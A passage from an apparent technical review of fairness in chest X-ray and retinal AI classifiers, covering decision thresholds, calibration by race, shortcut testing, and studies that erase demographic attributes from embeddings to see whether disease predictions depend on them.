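where $c_{\mathrm{FP}}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_{\mathrm{FN}}$ the cost of a missed case. If missing an effusion is four times as bad as a false alarm, everyone with a probability above 0.20 should be flagged. Lowering the threshold for one group would then flag some of its patients while leaving equally sick patients in another group unflagged.

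Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue against equal error rates because a perfectly accurate score will produce different error rates in two groups if risk is distributed differently in them. Forcing the rates to match then means misclassifying people whose risk is known. They prefer the most accurate risk estimates available and one threshold for everyone. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, similarly argues that equalising false positive rates moves thresholds away from the point where errors do the least harm. It accepts different thresholds where the groups have different interests at stake, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept them where a decision has wide effects beyond the person concerned, as in lending or university admissions.

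The effusion scores illustrate this conflict. Suppose a network identifies race perfectly and has learned that effusions are rarer among Black patients, and that effusions look the same in everyone. To be calibrated within each group, it must lower every Black patient's logit by the difference in the log-odds of disease. In CheXpert that difference is 0.35, or about 0.22 standard deviations for a network that separates effusions from other images as well as this one does. The observed shift on the original images is 0.19. For MIMIC-CXR the same calculation gives 0.34 standard deviations, and the observed shifts are 0.19 and 0.26. So the shift that makes the network miss more effusions in Black patients is no larger than calibration would require under these assumptions. But smaller effusions in Black patients would also lower their scores, so the match doesn't prove that the network uses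 race in this way.

An auditor can settle part of the dispute by checking calibration in each group. Suppose the network predicts a probability of effusion near 0.30 for a set of the original test images. If 30% of the White patients and 40% of the Black patients in that set have an effusion, the network underestimates Black patients' risk, and a lower threshold for them corrects an error that both sides would recognise. If the share is 30% in both groups, a lower threshold for Black patients means accepting more false alarms per detected effusion among them, which needs a separate justification. The check should use the original images because resampling changes the disease rates and therefore the calibration.

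A calibration check depends on the accuracy of the labels. If radiologists overlook more effusions in one group, scores calibrated to their reports will be too low for that group, and the check will not reveal the error. Corbett-Davies and Goel also point out that calibrated scores can be used to discriminate. A bank that bases its risk estimates only on neighbourhood, ignoring applicants' finances, may have calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy people. Similarly, a network that relied on a group's base rate more than on the image could be calibrated and still serve that group's sick patients badly.

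Correcting scores or thresholds by group also requires the hospital to use the patient's race. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) notes that adding group membership to a model usually repairs miscalibration, but that using race may reinforce harmful beliefs about inherent differences between groups, and that this harm can outweigh the gain in accuracy. In the United States, a federal rule on discrimination in health programmes also applies. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), explains that providers using a tool with race as an input must make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination, and that race attracts more scrutiny than age. The letter's example is an equation for kidney function that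 gave different results for "Black" and "non-Black" patients and led to fewer specialist referrals and transplant listings for Black patients.

A race-specific threshold would presumably count as such an input, even if it were meant to detect more disease in Black patients. A shared threshold does not use race, but it can have unequal effects. In July 2026, HHS (2026) announced a final rule that ends liability for unequal effects under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race. The rule appears to lower the legal risk of a shared threshold but not of a race-specific one.

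A hospital that set thresholds by race would also need a rule for patients with no recorded race and for those who belong to more than one group. Thresholds for small groups are also imprecise. The uncertainty in the effusion shift for Black patients is 0.09 standard deviations, half the size of the shift, so a threshold fitted to this sample could correct too much or too little. A hospital can avoid some of these problems by setting thresholds on something other than race. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by choosing a separate threshold for each X-ray view. Hospitals already record the view, but this approach can close only the part of the gap that comes from how the images were taken.

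## Testing whether the disease prediction depends on the attribute

Comparing logits can't show whether a network's use of race causes Black patients' lower effusion scores. Researchers therefore change how strongly a network encodes the attribute, or remove it from the embedding, and check whether the disease predictions change.

### Networks that encode more and networks that encode less

The weakest version of this test compares networks that already differ. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR, using four labels, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and race and sex together), six training algorithms, 12 hyperparameter settings and three random seeds. For each network, they fitted a linear probe to the frozen embeddings and measured the difference between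 two groups in how often the network missed disease. They used the false-positive rate for "no finding" and the share of missed cases for the other labels.

Networks with a higher probe AUROC had larger gaps, with correlations of 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung. Judging by the reported p-values, each correlation was calculated from only 24 to 34 networks. The correlations also can't show that the encoding caused the gaps, because something else that varied between the networks, such as the amount of regularisation, could have changed both.

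Yang and colleagues also tested the same networks on five outside datasets. A small fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR often didn't carry over, and in five of 16 combinations of label and attribute, networks that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR were less fair on the outside data. The researchers then compared ways for a developer with only MIMIC-CXR to choose among networks with acceptable accuracy. On average over 42 combinations of dataset, label and attribute, choosing the network from which a probe recovered the attribute least accurately gave smaller gaps on the outside data than choosing the one with the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR. The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁴ is far smaller than 42 comparisons could produce, so it probably reflects the number of bootstrap draws. The evidence for race is thin, because CheXpert is the only outside dataset that records race, and at most eight of the 42 combinations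 involve it.

### Shortcut testing

A developer who can retrain the network can vary the encoding deliberately. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, added a second prediction layer for the attribute to a disease network and controlled how much it influenced the backbone. At each training step, the backbone's weights $\theta$ change by

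$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{disease}} + \gamma\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{attribute}}\right),$$

where the two $L$ terms are the prediction errors for disease and attribute, and $\eta$ is the step size. With a positive $\gamma$ the backbone learns to encode the attribute, with a negative one it learns to hide it, and at zero this is ordinary disease training. The multitask network that learned disease, sex and race together corresponds to a single positive value.

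The researchers trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 values of $\gamma$. They used a linear probe to measure how strongly each network encoded the attribute, used error rates to measure its unfairness, and correlated the two. For age, they measured unfairness by how steeply the TPR and FPR change per year. A slope of 0.01 means the odds of a positive call change by about 10% per decade. They call the use of an attribute a shortcut only when it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, so a network may use age legitimately.

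They tried this on effusion in the NIH data and on two altered versions of the training set. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger age encoding went with more unequal error rates.

| Training data | Age gap, patients with and without effusion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 years | 0.22 |
| Biased by dropping images | 11 years | 0.67 |
| Balanced by dropping images | about 0 | −0.12 (not significant) |

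Comparing the last two rows gives the best direct evidence that a probe score can't show whether the disease prediction uses the attribute. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years in predicting it, error rates changed by 47% per decade of age in those trained on the biased data and by 1.6% in those trained on the balanced data.

Brown and colleagues also applied the test to race, with networks that detect an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) in CheXpert's Black and White patients. Across 123 networks, stronger race encoding correlated with larger differences in error rates (correlation 0.47). Some networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate, so race seems to have added little to the diagnosis. In a skin-disease classifier, by contrast, performance on acne varied widely with age, but changing the age encoding did not significantly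 change that variation, so it must have another cause, perhaps how acne looks at different ages.

The two outcomes are less distinct than that suggests. The acne correlation was 0.18 with a p-value of 0.07, and the original effusion correlation, which the researchers count as shortcut learning, was 0.22. With roughly a hundred networks in each comparison, chance could easily produce the difference. An auditor can use the test to check whether a way of training produces shortcuts, but not to measure how much one finished network relies on them. The auditor also needs the training data and enough computing power to train over a hundred networks.

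### Mislabelling one group's patients

Bias in the labels gives a network a reason to encode the attribute. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, ran the experiment that Jones and Glocker later summarised, in which they marked 25% of one group's diseased patients as healthy. The results depended on subgroup separability, their term for how easily a network can tell the groups apart. It enters the disease prediction through

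$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ the disease label and $a$ the group. When $p(a \mid x)$ is close to 0 or 1, each group can get its own rule; otherwise everyone gets much the same blend of the rules.

The researchers then ran SPLIT, the linear probe, on every network, covering 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. Separability ranged from an AUROC of 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Among networks trained on the biased labels, the probe's score rose with separability. Among networks trained on the original labels, the two were not significantly associated, and Jones and colleagues conclude that these networks don't appear to exploit the attribute. With 11 points, the test could miss a moderate association, and the original labels may also be biased. The equation also implies that where the groups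 are hard to separate, biased labels harm all groups about equally, so an audit that compares error rates between groups will not reveal the harm.

### Removing the attribute from the embedding

An auditor who can't retrain the backbone can still change the embeddings, usually by making the groups' average embeddings equal. A linear prediction layer then gives the groups the same average logit, because $w \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_2)$ is zero for any weights $w$. Several methods do this, and they remove different information from the embeddings.

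Residualisation subtracts from each embedding whatever a linear regression predicts from the attribute alone. For a two-group attribute, that prediction is the average embedding of the patient's own group. Suppose women average (4, 1) on a two-number embedding and men average (0, 1). The embeddings of a woman at (5, 2) and a man at (1, 2) both become (1, 1), which is each patient's difference from their own group's average. This calculation requires each patient's sex.

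Projection removes the whole direction that separates the averages. With $\hat d$ the difference $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_2$ scaled to length 1,

$$\tilde x = x - (x \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d .$$

In the example, both patients become (0, 2). The first number has gone for everyone, along with any information about disease that it held.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) reaches the same goal while changing the embeddings as little as possible. For two groups it is

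$$\tilde x = x - \delta\, \frac{\delta^\top C^{-1}(x - m)}{\delta^\top C^{-1}\delta},$$

where $m$ is the average embedding and $C$ the covariance matrix. On the data used to fit it, no linear classifier can then recover the attribute. Like projection, it sacrifices one direction for every patient and doesn't need the patient's group at test time.

Whichever method the auditor uses, they then refit the disease classifier on the altered embeddings, with the same penalty as before, and record how much its AUROC drops on held-out patients.

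### Sex, race and heart failure in six frozen models

Kim and colleagues ran this test by residualisation on 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images, for 24 patient attributes, ten X-ray findings and six frozen models. They also measured how strongly each attribute is associated with the findings in the data, using the odds ratio, which is the odds of a finding among patients with the attribute divided by the odds among those without it. The table gives the absolute value of the ratio's logarithm, averaged over the findings.

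| Attribute | Probe AUROC | Association with findings | AUROC lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.38 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.35 | 0.015 |
| Age | (continuous) | 0.23 | 0.012 |
| Race, Black or White | 0.830 | 0.24 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | 0.09 | under 0.001 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to recover but among the least useful for diagnosis. Heart failure was harder to recover but the most useful, which makes medical sense because it enlarges the heart and puts fluid in the lungs. Across all 1,440 combinations, the attribute's association with the finding explained 51% of the variation in lost AUROC, and adding the probe's score raised this by less than one percentage point. The ranking of attributes was nearly identical in all six models.

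Race does not fit this account easily. It is as strongly associated with the findings as age is, but removing it reduced disease-prediction performance by an eighth as much. Kim and colleagues explain that race's association is concentrated in a few findings and largely reflects other illnesses, which the embedding can represent without race.

A small loss of AUROC does not show that a network ignores race. Suppose that a fifth of patients are Black and that effusion rates match those in CheXpert, 40.7% for White patients and 32.7% for Black patients. Suppose also that a network separates diseased from disease-free patients by 1.6 standard deviations, identifies race perfectly, and lowers every Black patient's score by 0.22 standard deviations to reflect the lower rate. At a threshold that gives White patients a TPR of 0.78 and an FPR of 0.20, Black patients have a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR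 of 0.14. Without the adjustment for race, overall AUROC would fall by only about 0.001. The measured loss of 0.0015 is therefore compatible with the network using race in a way that changes many diagnoses.

The same problem affects the study's result on subgroup gaps. For each model and finding, the researchers subtracted the worst-served racial group's AUROC from the best-served group's. This gap averaged 0.069 over nine models. In the six main models, removing race changed the gap only from 0.071 to 0.070, while removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened it to 0.079. The researchers conclude that the gap doesn't come from a linear demographic pathway. But residualisation subtracts the same vector from everyone in a racial group, so their scores all shift by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. The group's AUROC can change only because refitting alters the weights,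 so the gap would probably have stayed about the same even if race had been shifting the scores.

Much of the 0.069 difference may also be noise, which any best-minus-worst difference contains, since the groups' AUROCs averaged over findings were nearly equal, ranging from 0.752 to 0.767. Kim and colleagues found larger gaps of 0.14 to 0.17 in specificity and FPR for age and race, but tested how removal affected the AUROC gaps.

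These tests cover only linear use, and an MLP could still recover sex and race after residualisation. When the researchers repeated the removal for five attributes with a nonlinear method, sex and race again had the smallest effects, about a fifth of heart failure's. Other attempts at removal have also left information that nonlinear models can recover. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), nonlinear probes detected demographic information in CheXpert networks that linear probes had missed. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* describes a training method that reduced demographic disparities, but MLPs still predicted sex with 82.5% accuracy afterwards.

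### Shortcut or biology: the matched test

When removing the attribute lowers accuracy, there are two possible explanations. Effusions are more common in older people, so the classifier may give older-looking patients higher scores regardless of the state of their lungs. Or the disease may change the image in some of the same ways as ageing, so removing age also removes signs of disease. Sharma calls the first a shortcut and the second an overlap, and in November 2026 proposed a test to distinguish them. A shortcut works only if age or sex predicts the disease in the data, so it should disappear among patients for whom neither does.

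1. Project the age direction (60 and over against under 60) and the sex direction out of the embeddings, refit the disease classifier and record the loss of AUROC.
2. Pair each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years. Within the pairs, age and sex say almost nothing about who is ill.
3. Refit the classifier on the pairs alone, remove age and sex again, and record the loss.
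4. Shuffle age and sex between patients 20 times and repeat the removal. Removing any two directions costs something, and the average shuffled loss estimates how much.
5. Subtract the shuffled loss from the real one to get the excess, and average over 20 different pairings.

An excess near zero suggests a shortcut, and a clearly positive excess suggests an overlap. Sharma applied the test to six frozen models, three for retinal photographs and three for chest X-rays, with two diagnostic tasks each. Removal lowered AUROC in all 12 settings. The chest X-ray results below are from NIH images, with AUROC losses shown as positive numbers.

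| Finding and model | Loss, all patients | Excess, matched on age | Excess, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, RAD-DINO | 0.016 | 0.0017 | −0.0005 |
| Cardiomegaly, DINOv2-B | 0.026 | 0.0059 | 0.0000 |
| Cardiomegaly, DINOv2-L | 0.023 | 0.0080 | 0.0002 |
| Effusion, RAD-DINO | 0.013 | −0.0003 | −0.0004 |
| Effusion, DINOv2-B | 0.022 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Effusion, DINOv2-L | 0.016 | 0.0000 | −0.0003 |

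Matching on age alone would have suggested that these models represent cardiomegaly and ageing similarly. Matching on sex as well removed the excess, so the classifiers had been using sex. An auditor should therefore match on every attribute that the erasure removes.

Nine of the 12 settings had both kinds of matching, and in all nine the excess was within 0.001 of zero. The other three used PAPILA, a small retinal dataset with only 79 matched pairs, too few to split by sex. PAPILA had the largest losses on all patients, from 0.032 to 0.090, but none of its three models showed an excess loss after age matching. One gained 0.017, which suggests that chance moves results on 79 pairs by more than the 0.005 that Sharma gives as the test's resolution.

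The estimate of the test's resolution comes from experiments with known answers. When Sharma generated labels that depended on age only through a shortcut, the test wrongly reported an overlap in three of six trials with one model, with excesses of up to 0.005. The test can also miss real overlaps. After diseased patients' embeddings were shifted along the age direction by half a standard deviation, removal lowered performance by 0.125 on all patients, but the matched excess was only 0.007, because the refitted classifier recovered much of the lost signal from correlated directions. Finding no excess therefore rules out a large overlap of this kind but not a small one.

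Sharma also defines "shortcut" more broadly than Brown and colleagues do in shortcut testing. Sharma counts any reliance on age or sex that depends on their association with the disease, even if the association is real and holds at the hospital that will use the model. Brown and colleagues count such reliance only if it also distorts the error rates without much gain in accuracy. The matched test has not yet been applied to race, since none of its datasets records it. An auditor using CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR could match patients on race as well.

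### Error rates after erasure

Another audit from November 2026, by Askari and Golnari, measured how erasure affects missed disease. They used LEACE to remove sex, race and age together from frozen CheXpert embeddings, trained small MLPs on the resulting embeddings, and compared each group's FPR for "no finding" with that of the largest group (patients aged 60 to 80, or White patients). Each figure is the average of three training runs.

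| Group | BiomedCLIP, before and after | RAD-DINO, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167, 0.054 | 0.136, 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086, 0.035 | 0.069, 0.051 |
| Black patients | 0.095, 0.044 | 0.106, 0.096 |

Before erasure, the classifiers were much more likely to call a sick person healthy if that person was under 40. Erasure cut this gap by two thirds for one model and by a quarter for the other, and lowered AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02. The gap probably arose because young CheXpert patients more often have no finding, so a classifier that can read age gives them higher "no finding" scores even when they are sick. However, with BiomedCLIP, patients over 80 were underdiagnosed slightly less often than the reference group before erasure and slightly more often after it.

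The result for race is inconclusive. The confidence interval for the BiomedCLIP change included zero, and with RAD-DINO the racial gap hardly changed. Because the researchers erased all three attributes at once, any narrowing might come from removing age, as Black patients in CheXpert are younger on average. The intervals rest on only three training runs. The researchers also fitted LEACE on both training and test patients, which is fine for analysis but impossible for a tool in use. The erasure was incomplete as well. On RAD-DINO, a linear probe on patient averages still recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.68, and an MLP did so with 0.994.

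### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Attribute | Backbone | Data | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Age, race, sex | Trained for the task | MIMIC-CXR | Error-rate gaps | More encoding, larger gaps |
| Brown and colleagues | Race | Trained for the task | CheXpert | Error-rate gaps | More encoding, larger gaps |
| Kim and colleagues | Race, sex | Frozen | MIMIC-CXR | AUROC | Almost no effect |
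| Sharma | Age, sex | Frozen | NIH, retina | AUROC | Losses that matching explains |
| Askari and Golnari | Age, race, sex | Frozen | CheXpert | Error-rate gaps | Age gaps narrow, race unclear |

The choice of dataset can't be the whole explanation, because experiments on MIMIC-CXR found a clear link between race encoding and gaps, but also almost no effect from removing race. How closely the attribute is correlated with the disease in the training data matters more, as experiments on the biased and balanced versions of the NIH data showed.

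Freezing the backbone is a more plausible cause. Both studies that trained the backbone for the task found a link with race, whereas with a frozen backbone only the small final classifier can learn that race predicts the disease labels. But the frozen models in Askari and Golnari's audit still showed large age effects, so freezing doesn't prevent dependence. Sharma tested this directly by partly retraining a retinal model. On PAPILA, where the healthy patients are younger than the sick ones, accuracy stayed the same while the correlation between the glaucoma score and age among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On a larger dataset with a weaker link between age and glaucoma, accuracy rose from 0.83 to 0.91 and the correlation only from 0.11 to 0.15. The two datasets differ in size as well as in the strength of the link, and neither records race.

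The results clearly differ by attribute. Every study that examined age found that predictions depended on it. Predictions depended on sex for cardiomegaly, but hardly at all on average over ten findings. For race, Sutariya and Petersen took the similarity between disease networks and the ImageNet network as a sign of little or no racial shortcut learning. The cardiomegaly networks in shortcut testing are the best evidence against that interpretation.

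The choice of measure probably explains most of the remaining disagreement. All three studies in the table that compared error rates found some dependence. The one that found almost none for race used AUROC, which barely changes when one group's scores all shift by the same amount. Lotfinia and colleagues found racial differences in FPR at a shared threshold but none in AUROC. An experiment could settle the matter by erasing race alone from a network trained end to end, refitting the prediction layer, and comparing the groups' TPR and FPR before and after on a resampled test set. None of the five studies did this.

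### Does fairness require a network that can't tell the groups apart?

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that keeping race out of embeddings, which developers might do to prevent discrimination, is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

If the embeddings have the same distribution in every group, so do the predictions, since they are computed from the embeddings. The network must then call the same share of each group diseased, which causes errors whenever the disease is more common in one group. For two groups, the error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence, which is 8 percentage points for effusion in CheXpert. Even a network that detects disease perfectly and encodes nothing else about the patient would fail the requirement that embeddings have the same distribution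 in every group, because its average output would differ between the groups.

A weaker requirement is that, among patients with the same diagnosis, the embeddings have the same distribution in each group. This allows for differences in prevalence and equalises the error rates, but the scores then generally can't be calibrated within each group. It also doesn't account for severity. If one group's patients arrive with more advanced disease, the backbone has to give their images the same range of embeddings as the milder cases in the other group, so two patients with equally severe disease would get different scores because of their group. Distributions that are equal on one hospital's data may also differ at another hospital.

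Petersen and colleagues point out that a hospital can pursue equal error rates directly, without constraining the embeddings. They accept that softer methods, which only discourage a network from encoding more than it needs, may help. When the aim is to prevent shortcuts, they suggest shortcut testing.

Their argument seems to conflict with the finding that networks encoding less were fairer at new hospitals. Jones and Glocker offer a way to reconcile the two. Ordinary training should encode race only if race helps to predict the labels once the visible signs of disease are accounted for. Removing it then loses information that is useful on data like the training data. They prove that when the test data follow the same distribution as the training data, removing something that ordinary training would have encoded always worsens performance. Removal can help only when the training data contain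 a bias that the new setting lacks. They also trained networks on deliberately biased data and tested them on clean data. Methods that strip out the attribute raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group where the groups were easy to tell apart, as they are in chest X-rays, and lowered it for both groups where they were harder to tell apart.
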